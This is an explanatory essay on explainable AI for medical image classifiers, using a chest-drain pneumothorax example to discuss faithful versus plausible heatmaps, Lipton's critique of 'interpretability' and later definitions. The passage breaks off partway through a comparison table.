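# Explainable AI for medical image classification and the problem of defining interpretability

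## What does a medical image classifier do, and who wants it explained?

A medical image classifier is a computer program that takes an X-ray, a scan or a photograph of the skin and returns a score for each condition its developers trained it to recognise. Radiologists already use such programs to help read mammograms, find lung nodules and detect bleeding in the skull. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for practising radiologists, most of these programs are black boxes, meaning the user sees the image and the prediction but not how the program got from one to the other. The field of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) tries to explain how such programs reach their predictions.

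Researchers often describe the goal as interpretability, but they disagree about what the word means. Zachary Lipton argued in "The Mythos of Model Interpretability" (2016) that it covers several different ideas. An explanation, in the broad sense, is anything a system presents about a prediction besides the prediction itself, such as a coloured overlay on the image, a similar case from the archive or a written reason.

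### From pixels to a score

In a hypothetical case, a patient on a hospital ward has a chest X-ray, and a classifier returns "pneumothorax, 0.9". A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung partly or wholly collapse. On the X-ray, the edge of the lung appears as a thin line with no lung markings beyond it. Doctors often treat it by putting a tube, called a chest drain, through the chest wall to let the air out.

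The program starts from a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues, 2025) tests a chest X-ray system that resizes each image to 1,025 by 1,025 pixels, so its input is a little over a million numbers. For years the dominant design for processing these numbers has been the convolutional neural network, a stack of layers, each of which does some arithmetic and passes its results to the next. *Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018) describes this design for radiologists.

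Most of the arithmetic is simple. A kernel is a small grid of numbers, typically 3 by 3. The program lays the kernel over one patch of the image, multiplies each of the nine numbers by the pixel underneath, adds up the products, then moves along by a pixel and repeats. Suppose the kernel has −1s in its left column, 0s in the middle and 1s in the right. The sum is 0 over a patch of even grey, and 3 × (200 − 10) = 570 over a patch where the brightness rises from 10 on the left to 200 on the right. The sums from all positions form a new grid, the feature map. With this kernel, the map has high values wherever the X-ray has a vertical edge that is dark on the left and light on the right.

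Other kernels produce different feature maps. The program usually sets negative values to zero, and at intervals it shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block. Later layers apply their kernels to the feature maps of earlier layers, which lets them respond to combinations of edges, then to textures and larger shapes. The last layers combine the remaining numbers into one total per condition, and a final function converts each total to a score between 0 and 1. Developers usually choose the sigmoid function for findings that can occur together, because it scores each finding separately. It turns a total of 2.2 into a score of 0.9. They choose softmax for conditions that exclude one another, because it makes the scores add up to 1.

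Nobody types the kernels in. Developers collect images with known answers, the labels, and let a training procedure find the numbers. The labels may come from radiologists who looked at each image, but for large public datasets software has sometimes extracted them from written reports, and Rudolph and colleagues warn that their quality is mixed. For each training image the program computes a score and then a loss, a number that grows as the score departs from the label. With the common cross-entropy loss, a true pneumothorax that scores 0.9 costs 0.11 and one that scores 0.1 costs 2.30. The procedure then nudges every parameter (every number in every kernel, and every weight in the last layers) in the direction that lowers the loss:

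w := w − α · ∂L/∂w

Here w is the parameter, L is the loss and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. After many passes through the images, the scores come close to the labels. The classifier can learn any pattern of pixels that lowers the loss, whether or not a radiologist would accept it as a sign of disease.

General-purpose multimodal models, the kind behind consumer chatbots, now also read medical images and can write out reasons for their answers. But The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reported in 2026 that the best of 16 models scored 758 out of a possible 2,000 points on RadLE 2.0, a test of 200 radiology cases, while radiologists scored 988.7.

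### How developers test a classifier

Developers hold back some labelled images, called the test set, and ideally use them only once, at the end of development. The two most important measures are sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the classifier correctly labels as having it, and specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it correctly labels as not having it.

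Sensitivity and specificity both depend on a threshold, the score above which the program raises an alert. A threshold of 0.5 is common, as *G4 & the balanced metric family* notes, but manufacturers set their own, and the choice has large effects. In a sample of 200 inpatient X-rays, Rudolph and colleagues found that the manufacturer's threshold of 0.208 for pneumothorax gave a sensitivity of 76.0% and a specificity of 90.3%, while a threshold of 0.079 gave 96.0% and 71.4%. At the lower threshold, the program found five more of the 25 pneumothoraces but raised 33 more false alarms among the other 175 patients. With so few true cases, the gain in sensitivity could be due to chance (p = 0.103), but the loss of specificity was statistically significant.

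To compare classifiers without settling on a threshold, researchers plot sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus the specificity) at every threshold and measure the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen image with a pneumothorax scores higher than a randomly chosen one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Classifiers detect pneumothorax well. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* reported an AUC of 0.965 for a commercial product and cited a meta-analysis of 23 studies with a pooled sensitivity of 87% and a pooled specificity of 95%.

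Even with figures this good, the chance that an alert is right depends on how common the condition is among the patients being X-rayed. Rudolph and colleagues estimated that 12.5% of inpatient X-rays at their hospital showed a pneumothorax, against 2.5% of outpatient ones. If the pooled figures held in both groups, 1,000 inpatient X-rays would produce about 109 correct alerts and 44 false ones, and 1,000 outpatient X-rays about 22 correct and 49 false. The same program at the same setting would therefore be right in roughly 71% of its alerts for inpatients and 31% for outpatients. A score of 0.9 also doesn't mean a 90% chance of disease unless the developers have calibrated the scores, which means checking that about nine in ten patients who score 0.9 have the condition. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* found that performance also differed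 between centres, even though pneumothorax was among the findings on which the product did best.

Sensitivity, specificity and AUC all measure how well a classifier's outputs match the correct answers. A classifier that gets its right answers from an irrelevant cue will score well on all three if the test images contain the same cue.

### Why the parameters do not explain the score

In one sense, nothing about the classifier is hidden. Its developers can print every parameter and repeat every multiplication between the X-ray and the output of 0.9. Yamashita and colleagues put the number of learnable parameters in the millions. For example, a single layer that turns 64 feature maps into another 64 with 3 by 3 kernels needs 64 × 64 × 9 = 36,864 weights. If each output map measures 256 by 256, that layer performs about 2.4 billion multiplications for one image.

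More time to read the numbers would not solve the problem. The parameters are the same for every patient, so they cannot show what distinguished this X-ray from the previous one. The intermediate results differ between patients, but most have no meaning that a doctor could name. The edge kernel above is readable because it works directly on pixels, but a kernel twenty layers further on works on sums of sums, and a value of −0.03 inside it corresponds to nothing in a radiology textbook. That value matters only in combination with thousands of others, some of which may cancel it out.

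Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Explainability* that developers used to design the features by hand for each task, which kept the models comprehensible but limited what they could do. For example, a program might measure the gap between the lung and the chest wall and raise an alert above a certain number of millimetres, and anyone could check that measurement with a ruler. Deep networks learn their own features and are more accurate, but those features are harder to interpret.

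### Who asks, and what they ask

The radiologist wants to know whether to believe the score of 0.9 for this patient. She has the X-ray and her own opinion of it. If she sees no lung edge where one should be, the program may have picked up something she missed, or it may have responded to a fold of skin. She can't tell which from the score alone. Lago and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) write that an explanation lets doctors compare the reasoning behind an output with their own clinical judgement.

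Developers want to know what the model learned from the whole training set and where it will fail, so that they can fix it before hospitals discover the failures. They would be far more interested in a cue that appears in a few hundred images than in the details of any one image.

A regulator has to judge whether the product is safe and effective for its intended patients, and bases much of that judgment on testing that involves no explanations. When a manufacturer builds explanations into the product, Lago and colleagues want a standard way to evaluate them so that regulators can compare devices.

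The patient wants to know why somebody made a particular decision about him. The doctor probably made that decision, based on the patient's breathlessness, examination and history as well as the X-ray, so an explanation of the classifier's score covers at most one part of it. The framework of Lago and colleagues includes patients only indirectly, as the people to whom a doctor must explain things. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* adds that patients may hesitate to accept AI-assisted decisions that lack transparency.

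A good answer for one of these people can be nearly useless to another. An overlay on one X-ray might settle the radiologist's doubt, but the regulator would learn almost nothing from it about the next ten thousand patients. An AUC of 0.965 is relevant to the regulator, but it doesn't help a man who wants to know why he has a tube in his chest.

### What kind of explanation?

Researchers disagree even about what counts as explainability. Lago and colleagues list confidence ratings as a form of explainability, along with overlays and similar cases. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* treats uncertainty estimates as a complement to explanations, because they describe how reliable a prediction is without giving a reason for it. Researchers agree more on three distinctions that apply across methods.

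Explanations differ in scope. A local explanation covers a single prediction, such as the 0.9 for this X-ray, while a global explanation covers the model's overall behaviour, such as which features raise the pneumothorax score across a thousand patients. Neither can replace the other. An overlay in the right place on one image does not guarantee the same for the next image or for a different scanner. A developer who learns that a model often responds to an irrelevant cue still does not know whether it did so for a particular patient. Researchers sometimes build a global explanation by combining local ones from many patients, but any errors in the local explanations carry over.

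Explanations also differ in where they come from. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied after the model is trained, and it may not show how the model works. An inherently interpretable model is one whose own steps are meant to be readable, so it needs no separate explanation. Lago and colleagues call this "intrinsic explainability or model interpretability", using the disputed word specifically for a property that designers build into the architecture. Post-hoc methods dominate in radiology, largely because the products in use are already black boxes.

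The most important distinction for safety is between faithful explanations, which match what the model computed, and plausible ones, which look right to a human expert. A radiologist can check plausibility by outlining the abnormal region in the image and seeing how far the explanation agrees with her outline. Checking faithfulness requires access to the model, because it means finding out what affected the model's score.

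To see how the two come apart, go back to the ward and suppose that the patient already has a chest drain. His doctors put it in yesterday, and today's X-ray is to show whether the lung has re-expanded. It has not. The classifier returns 0.9, which is correct, along with a heatmap, a coloured overlay that scores each region of an image by its supposed importance to the prediction. The heatmap covers the collapsed lung. The radiologist finds this reassuring, since it is where she would have pointed herself. But many of the pneumothorax images in the training set also came from patients under treatment, so a drain was a good predictor of the label, and in this example the score came almost entirely from the drain. The heatmap is plausible and unfaithful. A heatmap that lit up the drain would have been faithful and implausible, and a good deal more useful, because it would have put her on her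 guard. (The drain is a real hazard for such models; Rudolph and colleagues describe it as a known bias that the developers of their system took steps to reduce.)

The mistake doesn't matter on today's X-ray, but it will next week, when the lung has re-expanded, the drain is still in place and the classifier again returns 0.9. It will also matter when a new patient arrives in the emergency department with a collapsed lung and no drain and gets a low score. That patient would have benefited most from an alert. The radiologist could not have foreseen either error from the heatmap, since a faithful heatmap of a model that did use the lung edge might have looked the same. To find out which feature the model used, someone has to test it, for example by painting the drain out of the image and running the classifier again to see whether the score is still 0.9.

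## What did Lipton argue about interpretability?

Machine learning researchers often call their models interpretable without saying what they mean. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) suggested that either they all share a definition that nobody has written down, or the term is ill-defined and claims about it only sound scientific. If they shared a definition, they would want interpretability for similar reasons and pursue it in similar ways. Lipton found that both their reasons and their methods varied. Some researchers call a model interpretable when a person can understand how it works, while others accept an explanation produced afterwards, even if the workings stay hidden. Humans are interpretable only in the second sense, because they can give reasons for their decisions but nobody can read their brains.

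Lipton doesn't say how he chose the papers he discusses, so his survey can't measure how common the problem was, but a few clear conflicts are enough to rule out universal agreement. He revised the paper in 2017, and the magazine *ACM Queue* published a further version, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), in which he is blunter about the lack of any standard for a correct explanation.

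### What people want when they ask for it

Lipton infers that someone who knows a classifier's sensitivity, specificity and AUC but still asks for an interpretation cares about something those figures don't measure. In the 2018 version, he imagines an image classifier trained on photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. It may learn to call every orange object a basketball, and it will still do well on held-out photographs from the same collection. A medical image classifier that relies on chest drains to make a diagnosis has the same problem.

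Lipton finds five aims for interpretability in the literature. Many authors say that trust requires interpretability, and he asks what they mean by trust. If it is confidence that the model will perform well, good enough test results provide it. If it is a feeling of ease, an explanation may produce the feeling without making any patient safer. Trust can also mean willingness to hand over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. Suppose a radiologist and the pneumothorax classifier each miss 10 of the same 100 pneumothoraces. If they miss the same ten, letting the classifier read alone adds no missed cases. If the classifier misses ten that she would have caught easily, someone should keep checking it. A hospital can find out which is true from labelled X-rays, without any explanations.

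Another aim is to learn about causes. Classifiers learn associations, such as the one between smoking and lung cancer, and researchers hope that interpreting a model will suggest hypotheses to test. These associations can easily mislead. For example, a chest drain predicts a collapsed lung, but doctors insert it because the lung has collapsed.

A radiologist who makes the decision herself may want more information than a score. Lipton compares her to a PhD student who asks her advisor where to submit a paper and hears only the name of a conference. Even if the advice is good, the student can't combine it with what she already knows. Seeing similar X-rays from the archive might help the radiologist even if she learned nothing about how the classifier works.

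People also ask for interpretability because they want fair decisions. Courts use predictions of reoffending to decide whom to detain, and a high AUC gives little assurance that race played no part. In a passage that appears only in the earlier version, Lipton sets two conditions for an explanation that lets someone contest a decision. It must present clear reasoning based on falsifiable propositions, and there must be a natural way to dispute those propositions and change the decision if they are false. "The lung edge is two centimetres from the chest wall" meets the first condition, because another radiologist can measure the gap. The hospital meets the second if it corrects the diagnosis when that radiologist finds no edge. A heatmap alone gives the patient no statement to dispute. Lipton found little published work on contesting decisions, and *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt,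 Russell and Wachter, 2019) later urged researchers to develop interactive explanations for this purpose.

### The asthma patients

The remaining aim is transferability, the ability of a model to keep working when conditions change. Developers usually split one collection of data at random into training and test sets, so the test shows little about how the model would perform in any other setting. Lipton takes his main example from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015).

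In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability. The project also tried a system that learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

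The rule accurately described the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than the general population. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. But a hospital that used the model to decide on admission might have sent these patients home without the treatment that had kept them alive. A test set drawn from the same records would not have exposed the danger, because the rule improved predictions on those records.

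The team decided not to use the neural networks on patients. Caruana and colleagues write that if the rule-based system had learned the asthma pattern, the networks had "certainly" learned it too, although Caruana wrote "probably" in his 2017 slides. Both statements were inferences from the data and the rule-based system. The team knew several ways to repair a network, such as retraining it without the asthma patients, but they worried more about similar patterns that the rules had not revealed. They chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, because they could find the asthma weight and change it.

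Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features, including whether the chest X-ray showed a pneumothorax. They fitted a model of this form:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve showing how one feature raises or lowers the risk, and each fⱼₖ does the same for a pair of features. The model had 46 single-feature terms and 10 pairs. An expert can inspect, delete or redraw each term separately. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two patterns that the original project had not recognised, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. They believe the old neural network had learned the chest-pain pattern too, according to AAAS's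 *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract.

The case strongly supports Lipton's argument, because good test results did not mean good care. It also shows how much interpretation depends on the reader. The curve for asthma shows a lower risk but not the reason for it, which had to come from someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma.

### Three forms of transparency

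Lipton divides methods for making models interpretable into two families, while admitting that the boundary between them is not sharp. Transparency is about how the model works, and post-hoc explanation covers whatever else people can learn from the model.

The strictest form of transparency is simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but people are so slow at arithmetic that their limits can differ by only a few orders of magnitude. The pneumothorax classifier far exceeds any such limit, since a single layer with 2.4 billion multiplications would take one person about 76 years at one per second. It is harder to say whether decision trees, which sort patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, are simulatable. A tree with 20 levels can have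 over a million endpoints, far too many to read, but each patient goes through only 20 questions. Lipton suggests that simulatability may need two definitions, one based on the size of the model and the other on the computation needed for one prediction.

Decomposability requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. Caruana and colleagues relied on it when they picked out the asthma term. They also built a model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Nobody could hold them all in mind at once, but a doctor could still read any one term. The pneumothorax classifier has meaningful inputs and perhaps a few readable edge kernels, but its deeper layers don't meet the requirement.

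A linear model's weights can mislead even when they are easy to read. Lipton gives the example of flu vaccination, whose association with flu can be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes age. Suppose vaccination halves the risk of flu, from 20% to 10% in old people and from 4% to 2% in young people. Suppose also that 80% of vaccinated people are old, but only 20% of unvaccinated people are. Then 8.4% of vaccinated people get flu, compared with 7.2% of unvaccinated people. A linear model without age would give vaccination a positive weight, as if it caused flu, while one with age would give it a negative weight.

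Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on new datasets. Deep learning has no such guarantee. One might be useful to a manufacturer that retrains its pneumothorax product every year, but it would not stop the model from relying on the chest drain, because a procedure that provably finds the best fit to the training data will use the drain if that improves the fit.

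### Four kinds of post-hoc explanation

The attraction of post-hoc explanations is that developers can add them to an accurate black box without changing its predictions. Lipton describes four kinds.

Text explanations often come from a second model. In one system Lipton discusses, researchers trained the second model to imitate human players' explanations of their moves in a game, so its output could sound right and still misdescribe the program that chose the moves. A hospital could train a second model on radiologists' reports in the same way. For an X-ray of a collapsed lung, that model might produce "visible lung edge, no markings beyond it", because radiologists write that about such images. Its output could be the same whether the classifier had used the lung edge or a chest drain in the image.

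Visualisation tries to show what a network has learned in general. Google researchers altered images to increase the values of chosen nodes inside a network, and dog faces appeared, probably because the training images included many animals. If a developer did this with the pneumothorax classifier and saw tubes, she would have reason to worry that it relied on chest drains.

The usual local explanation for an image is a saliency map. In the version Lipton describes, the program calculates ∂S/∂xᵢ for each pixel xᵢ, the rate at which the score S would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Lipton warns that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map. Another method, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour near one input. For an X-ray, it can divide the image into patches and estimate how much each contributes to the score. In the 2018 version, Lipton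 objects that the answer may depend heavily on the choice of patches. For example, if the drain and the lung edge fall in the same patch, LIME can't estimate their contributions separately.

Explanation by example shows earlier cases that the network represents similarly to the current one. The program compares hidden-layer values for the new X-ray with those for archived X-rays and returns the closest matches. Doctors also reason from past cases, so the format is familiar. If all five matches for a pneumothorax alert showed chest drains, a radiologist might well notice the drains. But if all five also showed collapsed lungs, she couldn't tell which similarity had produced the matches.

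In 2018 Lipton complained that researchers had "dodged the issue of correctness" for text explanations, sometimes by asking people which explanations they preferred. He saw the same gap in visualisation, where researchers discussed form and appeal without a rigorous standard of correctness.

### Do his conclusions hold up?

Lipton questioned the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. Linear models have the advantage in algorithmic transparency, but the other two forms of transparency depend on the inputs. Logistic regression on the pixels of a 1,025 by 1,025 X-ray would need over a million weights, and a person doing one multiplication per second would take twelve days to work through them. Each weight would apply to a pixel that shows lung in one patient and rib in the next. To match a deep network's performance, a linear model often needs heavily processed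 features that no longer have a plain meaning.

Lipton denies only that linear models are *strictly* more interpretable, that is, better in every sense and in every case. A small linear model with familiar inputs is still more transparent than a deep network in all three forms of transparency, and this helped the pneumonia project. Logistic regression learned the dangerous pattern like the other models, but the team could see the pattern and remove it.

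Lipton's most useful conclusion is that anyone who claims a model is interpretable must define the term. If the claim is about transparency, the author can show directly that the model has the property. If it is about post-hoc explanations, the author must state an objective and give evidence that the explanations achieve it. "Our pneumothorax detector is interpretable because it displays a heatmap" does neither. "Our heatmap helps radiologists reject false alerts caused by chest drains" states an objective, which the manufacturer could then test. It could give radiologists X-rays of re-expanded lungs with the drain still in place, show the heatmap to half of the radiologists, and count how many false alerts each group rejects.

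Lipton is probably too lenient on transparency. A proof can settle whether training reaches a unique solution, but simulatability depends on what people can do, and decomposability on what they find intuitive. A developer who claims either property for a model should test it with doctors.

He also warns that transparency can conflict with better care. Developers might win doctors' trust with a simple model but give up accuracy that would have helped patients. The pneumonia researchers did give up accuracy, at least as measured by AUC, but they were right to hesitate over the more accurate model because it might have put patients with asthma at risk. The later work suggests that they could have avoided this sacrifice. The additive model reached an AUC of 0.857 on its dataset, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a black-box method. The comparison table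 has no neural network, but Caruana and colleagues put the old networks about 0.02 above logistic regression, roughly level with the new model. However, all of these models used 46 named features, and pixels have no such names, so the result may not hold for X-rays.

In a later interview, Weights & Biases' *The Medical Machine Learning Landscape*, Lipton argued that some medical tasks are pure pattern recognition. Detecting diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs is one, because doctors know what to do once they have the diagnosis, so a more accurate diagnosis is better. He added that results on randomly held-out images nearly always raise doubts about performance in practice. Finding a new pneumothorax in the emergency department also looks like a pattern recognition task, provided the developers have tested the classifier on patients without chest drains.

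Lipton cautions that post-hoc explanations can mislead, especially when developers optimise them to satisfy users. He compares them to the explanations of college admissions officials who attributed decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when the real reason was race or gender. This can happen without any intent to deceive. For example, if a manufacturer asks radiologists to choose between two heatmap methods, they will tend to prefer the more plausible one, whether or not it is faithful to the model.

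### What do doctors want?

The title of Lipton's *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017) quotes an imaginary researcher who insists that doctors will refuse a neural network's diagnosis unless it comes with an explanation. Lipton had heard versions of this claim at many conferences, and he objected that hardly anyone had asked doctors what they wanted. His essay is based on his own impressions rather than a survey, so it establishes a gap in the argument for interpretability but not what doctors want.

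The gap matters because some demands are impossible to meet. Lipton's example is a bank customer who insists that whoever decides on his loan must understand what a loan is. No explanation added to a classifier could satisfy him, since the classifier has no such understanding. Nor could one satisfy a doctor who wanted the pneumothorax program to know why a collapsed lung is dangerous. But a doctor who wanted to know whether the program had been tested on patients with chest drains could get an answer from the manufacturer, without any explanation method.

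Lipton also responds to critics who dismiss interpretability altogether. They argue that we already trust doctors and judges whose decisions are not interpretable, so we have no reason to demand more of machines. Lipton replies that people explain their actions all the time. For example, every speaker at the conference could explain why they had submitted a paper and how they expected it to lead to a trip to California. He suspects that the critics also ask other people for their reasons.

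Lipton's distinctions make this compatible with the earlier paper, where he wrote that people might make decisions by one process and explain them by another. Human beings have none of the three forms of transparency, and their explanations can be incomplete or dishonest. But they can explain themselves by referring to how the world works, which even a simple linear model can't do. A radiologist who is asked why she diagnosed a pneumothorax can point to the lung edge, say what it means and answer a further question about whether the drain influenced her. Her answer may be wrong about her own mind, but it is still useful because a colleague can check what she said about the X-ray. The reply therefore refutes the claim that human decisions can't be explained at all. It doesn't show that human explanations are faithful or settle how much we should demand of a machine that outperforms the people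 we already trust.

### What the argument leaves open

Lipton shows that "interpretability" has several senses, but not that all of them must be vague. Some are already precise, most clearly the proof of a unique solution. He doesn't work out which form of interpretability serves which aim. The pneumonia case suggests that decomposability can help with transferability, but it is a single case.

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) call interpretability a "suitcase word", a term the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky coined for words that pack together many meanings. They allow that such a word can still be useful as an aspiration, and that a broader concept may unite its meanings. But when researchers use it in technical arguments, two papers can appear to disagree while discussing different things.

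Lipton's tone was harsher by 2023, when he and Chai taught *10-701* at Carnegie Mellon University. Their lecture slides for the course, *“Interpretable” Machine Learning*, use the phrase "waste-basket taxon", a biologist's term for a group of species that fit nowhere else. The slides also contain an argument against local explanations that is not in the 2016 paper. They argue that for one exact X-ray, the classifier's score is all there is to know about it. Anything more must describe its scores for other images, such as the same X-ray with the drain painted out or with every pixel slightly brighter. The designer of an explanation method must choose those images and decide how to summarise the results, and Lipton and Chai see no agreed basis for either choice. Two methods can therefore explain the same score of 0.9 differently, even if both are calculated correctly. However, this argument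 treats the classifier only as a mapping from images to scores. A network also produces intermediate results for each X-ray, and a researcher who could read them would learn something about this patient's score that no comparison with other images provides.

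## Can interpretability be defined?

Several researchers have answered Lipton's call to define interpretability. Most of their definitions refer to a person who understands something about a model, but the definitions differ in what that person must understand and how to check that they understand it. As a result, the pneumothorax classifier and its heatmap count as interpretable under some definitions but not others.

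### Understanding, predicting and finding the cause

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". They admit that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive, so their definition relies on a term that has no formal definition itself. It also seems to cover a heatmap that doesn't reflect how the model classified the image, as long as the radiologist understands the heatmap.

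Their account of when people need interpretability is more helpful. They trace the need to incompleteness, which arises when developers can't write down everything they want from a system. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which people can measure. If a hospital tests a classifier on only 25 pneumothoraces, the classifier's sensitivity is uncertain, but a statistician can calculate how uncertain. Nobody can do the same for misleading cues that no one has thought of. By contrast, a machine that sorts letters by postal code needs no explanations, because its mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that it works.

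Doshi-Velez and Kim also propose three levels of evaluation. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations on the real task. For example, radiologists could diagnose X-rays with and without the heatmap while researchers counted their errors. The baseline should be how much an explanation from another radiologist helps. Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks, often with lay people, who are cheaper to recruit. In forward simulation, for example, volunteers see an input and an explanation and try to predict the model's output, even when that output is wrong. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers measure a proxy instead, such as the size of a decision tree. Tree size is a sensible proxy only if earlier experiments have shown that people understand smaller trees better.

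The same heatmap could do well at one level and badly at another. Volunteers might learn that a bright patch near the top of the lung means a high score, while radiologists who use the heatmap make as many mistakes as before. Doshi-Velez and Kim leave open which cheap tests predict success on real tasks. They suggest trying many methods on many tasks and looking for factors that explain the results, such as how much time the user has. They concede that this would be expensive.

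According to *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020), Kim and colleagues had already defined interpretability as the degree to which a person can consistently predict a model's decisions, which is close to forward simulation. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, follows Biran and Cotton in defining it as how well a person can understand the cause of a decision. A model can meet the first definition without meeting the second. If chest drains and collapsed lungs always appear together in a collection of X-rays, a radiologist could use the lung edge to predict every score from a classifier that responds only to drains, without understanding what caused the scores.

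Miller reviewed more than 250 social science publications and found that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another. A radiologist may ask why the classifier reported a pneumothorax instead of a skin fold, which can also produce a line on the X-ray. A developer may ask why the score was 0.9 instead of the 0.5 that an earlier version gave. An answer to the developer's question might not help the radiologist, so how well someone understands the cause of the classifier's output depends partly on what they are asking.

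Murdoch and colleagues (2019) distinguish three properties that the other definitions tend to conflate. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the data, descriptive accuracy is how well an interpretation captures what the model learned, and relevance is whether the interpretation helps a particular audience with its problem. Suppose the classifier is accurate and relies on the drain, but its heatmap highlights the lung edge. The classifier's predictive accuracy is high, but the heatmap's descriptive accuracy is low. The heatmap would also have no relevance for a developer looking for misleading cues.

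### Should medical imaging have its own definition?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) contrasts the "explainability of black boxes" with the "interpretability of models". Rudin considers a model interpretable if people can understand it directly, so adding a heatmap to a black box doesn't make it interpretable. She also argues that the definition should depend on the domain. Developers make a model interpretable by restricting its form, and the right restrictions differ between tasks. For example, limiting a model to a short list of weights helps when the inputs are named features, but not when they are pixels.

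Wang, Karaman and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Interpretability in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, follow Rudin's advice. They consider the general frameworks of Lipton, Doshi-Velez and Kim, and Murdoch and colleagues too vague to be of much practical use, because those frameworks have to cover every kind of machine learning. Wang and colleagues start from what people do with medical images and arrive at five elements of interpretability:

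- Localizability means showing where in the image the features behind the prediction are, such as the upper edge of the left lung.
- Visual recognizability means describing what those features look like, such as a thin white line.
- Physical attribution means connecting them to something real, such as a two-centimetre layer of air.
- Model transparency means giving some understanding of how the model produces its output.
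- Actionability means giving information that leads someone to act, for example by retraining the model or ordering another scan.

A developer using the framework identifies the medical problem, chooses the prediction task, lists other goals such as fairness and trust, decides which elements serve those goals, and only then picks a method. Wang and colleagues work through several cases. They prioritize localizability for a program that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, since a clinician will examine any suspicious photograph. They add visual recognizability and physical attribution for breast cancer detection, because radiologists already have a standard vocabulary for describing tumours on mammograms.

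These cases show why a single definition would be awkward even within medical imaging. The framework is more useful for choosing an aim than for showing that a method achieves it. Wang and colleagues recommend saliency maps for localizability because they highlight parts of the image, but an unfaithful map highlights the wrong parts. Wang and colleagues also credit a group of visualisation techniques with transparency because these methods are meant to overcome the black box, which doesn't show that they succeed.

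### Is transparency a property of the model?

*Explainable Medical Imaging AI Needs Human-Centered Design* (Chen, Gomez et al., 2021) describes transparency as a relationship between an algorithm and its user. The paper compares transparency to an affordance, a design term for what an object allows a particular person to do. A staircase affords climbing to most adults but not to a baby. Similarly, a printout of a network's feature maps might be transparent to the engineer who built the network but useless to the radiologist. Developers therefore can't establish transparency by studying the algorithm alone. Lipton's algorithmic transparency is an exception, since a proof about the training procedure needs no user study.

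Chen and colleagues reviewed how medical imaging researchers had accounted for users. They searched three databases for work published between January 2012 and July 2021, found 2,508 records and included 68 studies that aimed to make models transparent. Only 30 studies specified the intended users, all of them clinical care providers. Teams that combined clinicians and engineers wrote 33 of the 68 studies. No study reported formative user research, which means finding out what users need before building the model, and only three evaluated the result with end users.

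The review ends in mid-2021 and covers only what the studies reported, so some teams may have consulted clinicians informally without reporting it. Even so, three evaluations in 68 studies is very few for a field that usually justifies its work by the benefits to doctors. Chen and colleagues recognise that clinicians have little time for experiments, and they accept published evidence about users, such as clinical guidelines, as a weaker substitute for repeated testing with clinicians.

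### Reaching the same answer by two routes

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, propose a mathematical definition that also depends on the user. Let m be the model, h the user's own way of drawing a conclusion, and τ a translation from the model's codes into terms the user understands. The model is interpretable to this user if, for every input x,

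τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

Barbiero and colleagues define inference equivariance by comparing two routes to an answer. In the first, the model draws a conclusion and someone translates it for the user. In the second, someone translates the input and the user draws her own conclusion. The model has inference equivariance if both routes always lead to the same answer.

Suppose a simple classifier receives only two features from each X-ray: x₁ is 1 if there is a thin line near the chest wall, and x₂ is 1 if lung markings extend to the wall. The radiologist diagnoses a pneumothorax when she sees a line with no markings beyond it. If there are markings beyond the line, she concludes that it is a skin fold. The table compares her answers with those of two possible classifiers.

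| Line (x₁) | Markings reach the wall (x₂) | Radiologist | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | no | 0 | 0 |
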